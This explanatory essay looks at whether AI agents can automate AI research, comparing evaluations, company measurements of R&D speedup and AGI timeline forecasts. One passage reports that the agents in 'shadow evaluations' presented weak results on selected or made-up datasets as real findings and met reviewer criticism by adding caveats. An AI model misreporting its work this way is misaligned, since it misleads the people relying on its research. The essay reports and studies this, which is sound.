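Many tests of automated research give an agent a number to improve. One is the NanoGPT speedrun, in which programmers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR estimated that people spent about 16 hours for each further 1% gain in speed, mostly on ideas that didn't work. It then gave six AI models the March 2026 record as a starting point and up to $10,000 of computing each, but they made only small contributions. Kirgis and colleagues cite a later large-scale search by the company Prime Intellect, which reported that its agents had beaten the human baseline.

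Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent like this to a robot that helps with the apple harvest. They note that Karpathy and the mathematician Terence Tao, among others, say AI picks only the low-hanging fruit. If that's right, the gains from a given model should come quickly and then stop until a better model can solve harder problems.

Other developers have submitted AI-written papers to conferences. A system called AI Scientist-v2 wrote three papers for a 2025 workshop, and one scored above the threshold for acceptance. But a single acceptance is weak evidence. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes.

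Kirgis and colleagues tried a different method, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but were not yet public. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing for experiments and full access to the web. It couldn't look up the answers because nobody had published them. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would any other submission.

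The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The papers did better on originality, scoring 3 and 2 out of 4, and the agents had even proposed directions close to those the authors had taken. But the agents tested these ideas on small datasets they had selected or made up, and presented the weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, finished early, and spent less than half their budget for model use.

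The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times. The reviewers never recommended acceptance, and many of the faults they found were ones the human authors later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Gwern's daydreaming program might fail because its critic can't recognise good ideas. These agents had fairly good critics, but couldn't use the criticism to come up with something better.

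Two papers are a small sample. An agent that succeeded on three out of four projects would still fail on two in a row about 6% of the time. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Several of the researchers, including Kapoor and Narayanan, had already argued publicly that AI will change society slowly, so the result suited them. The researchers did publish the reviews, and a run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness failed in nearly all the same ways. But both models are now out of date, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer ones on more papers.

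Some evidence already suggests that newer models have better research taste. In August, the AI Futures Project cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at it. But those tasks had checkable answers, while the agents in the shadow evaluations did badly partly because nobody had told them what would count as an answer.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have measured

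OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents used by its research staff were doing 3.1 standard workdays for every workday of human labour. At the start of June, they had run for less total time than people worked. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since January 2025, although the company also had more computing power.

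These figures measure how much OpenAI uses agents. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, 3.1 agent-workdays doesn't mean that the agents can replace 3.1 researchers. Over half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. This is weak evidence about their ability to plan, since a plan takes few words, but OpenAI also says that people still set its priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. It warns that the hardest tasks to automate will become the main bottleneck, as the speed calculation predicts.

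The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). During an 11-week investigation, METR saw results from unreleased models and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

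The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a speedup of 1.9 in Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. It attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. In informal polls, employees who used the best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considers this very weak evidence.

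METR's estimate depends a lot on its method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look more impressive. Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it didn't want to help other developers go faster.

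Anthropic's earlier figures were lower. Its September report on Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 or more, and its report on Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. METR also said that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

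A doubling of speed doesn't show that AI has acquired good research judgement. If AI only made engineering ten times faster, the speed formula would give a speedup of 2.2. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they use AI mainly as an assistant. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. But if engineering takes about 60% of the time, a speedup well above 2.5 would be hard to explain unless AI had also begun to help with the remaining work.

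METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

### The forecasts side by side

People often compare forecasts of "AGI" that are about different things. One forecast might be about a system that writes code, and another about a system that can replace every office worker.

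| Forecast | Milestone | When | What it assumes about novel reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy, October 2025 | AGI | About a decade away | Agents still lack important abilities, which will take years to develop |
| METR, February 2026 | AI does 99% of AI research and development | About 2032 | AI will eventually make nearly all research decisions |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An automated AI researcher that works under human supervision | By March 2028 | AI can do more than well-defined tasks, but people may still choose the goals |
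| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | An AI researcher good enough to replace a company's human researchers | Probably 2027 | Research taste keeps improving at least as fast as it has recently |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all office work | 35–65% chance before 2028 | AI matches top experts' judgement in virtually every field |

Karpathy gave his forecast on Patel's podcast. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting group, contrasted his much longer timeline with that of *AI 2027* and said he had based his on what was holding back coding agents. His forecast is more than a year old and predates the recent acceleration.

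The 2032 date comes from METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which uses a model with eight parameters. The AI Futures Project's model has 33. The METR researcher who built the smaller model objected that changing one uncertain parameter in the larger one could move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

The AI Futures Project partly answered this objection in August 2026 with a method that depends less on that parameter. It defines an automated coder as AI so useful that a company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The new method starts from uplift, here meaning how many times faster AI makes programmers. With no help from AI, uplift is 1, so the forecasters extrapolate uplift minus 1. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled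 every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20:

time = 5 months × log₂[(20 − 1) / (2 − 1)] ≈ 21 months

That gives the spring of 2028. If uplift in August had been only 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study of programmers, the same calculation would give 33 months, or the spring of 2029. METR thought its study's figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Errors in today's uplift change the result fairly little because the trend is exponential, but the calculation assumes that the trend continues until uplift reaches 20.

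In November, the project moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's findings to mean that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. They all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast in the group, a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

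The forecasters used several methods. Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty. Extending employees' estimates of their own productivity gives the middle of 2028. Among runs of their full model that matched a speedup of 1.7 in November 2026, the median was February 2027. These methods aren't independent, because several use data from Anthropic, and METR's report was the largest single reason for the change. The forecasters published quickly and warned that the modelling may contain errors.

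Their earliest date also relies on a doubtful assumption. In the median run behind the February 2027 result, AI had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. Unless models improved a great deal over the summer, that is hard to reconcile with the shadow evaluations, in which the agents showed poor judgement throughout. P-Zero's result suggests models may have improved, but only on tasks with checkable answers.

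The AI Futures Project's dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down much. That assumption may fail, because Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have both called for a slower pace. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki did so just as OpenAI published its figures on research. But a partial slowdown may achieve less than it appears to. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, the computing power it used for Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59% within a week. Researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop.

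### Forecasts that have already resolved

In October 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set a target of building an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026. OpenAI says it met the target on time. But the company both defined the milestone and judged whether it had been met, and the definition covers only well-defined tasks. Meeting the target is weak evidence that OpenAI will have a full AI researcher by March 2028.

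If METR's estimate is roughly right, two forecasts of how much AI would speed up research look too low. Even with Kokotajlo's aggressive settings, the AI Futures Project's August model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times faster by November 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi. If the true speedup is near the bottom of METR's range, Greenblatt's forecast was close.

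Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) made many predictions in *AI 2027* that people can now check. They have since explained that when they published the scenario, 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that the world was moving at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. It thought the section on automated coding in early 2026 had been accurate, but that the scenario had wrongly predicted that the Chinese government would bring its AI projects together by mid-2026. In November, the project estimated that the speedup from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Such a large change in under three months shows how uncertain the measurements are.

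Kokotajlo's dates have moved in both directions. By the start of 2026, his median for an automated coder was late 2029. In April, he moved it to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Frequent revision is reasonable when the evidence changes quickly, but it means the November forecast could easily move again when someone repeats METR's investigation at another company.

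### What better judgement would change

If models proved able to choose good research questions, the longest forecasts would shorten the most. Karpathy's forecast of a decade would be hard to defend, and METR's date of 2032 would probably move earlier. The AI Futures Project's forecasts would change less, because they already assume research taste will improve quickly. OpenAI might reach its target early.

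If models kept getting better at engineering but not at judgement, the AI Futures Project's date for a Superhuman AI Researcher would move back the most, because no company would give up all its human researchers for systems that couldn't tell whether a question was worth asking. The date for an automated coder would hardly change. OpenAI could perhaps still claim success in March 2028, because its definition allows human supervision and people could keep choosing the questions.

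In a plausible middle case, models judge well only when they can measure the result. AI companies would then improve existing methods very quickly, but would still develop new ways of learning only as fast as people could think of them. Benchmark scores would rise fast in this case too, so they couldn't show whether AI was close to replacing researchers.

An experiment could measure the ability to choose research questions separately from the ability to answer them. Human researchers and current models would each propose, say, 50 projects in the same area of AI. The same agents would carry out all 100 with equal budgets, and engineers would fix any programming failures. A year later, outside experts who didn't know who had proposed each project would judge which results were correct and useful to others. If the models' projects succeeded about as often as the researchers' did, human judgement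 would no longer be the obvious bottleneck, and forecasts of 2027 or 2028 would be much easier to believe. If nearly all the successful projects were the researchers', faster engineering would still speed up research, but by a limited amount.
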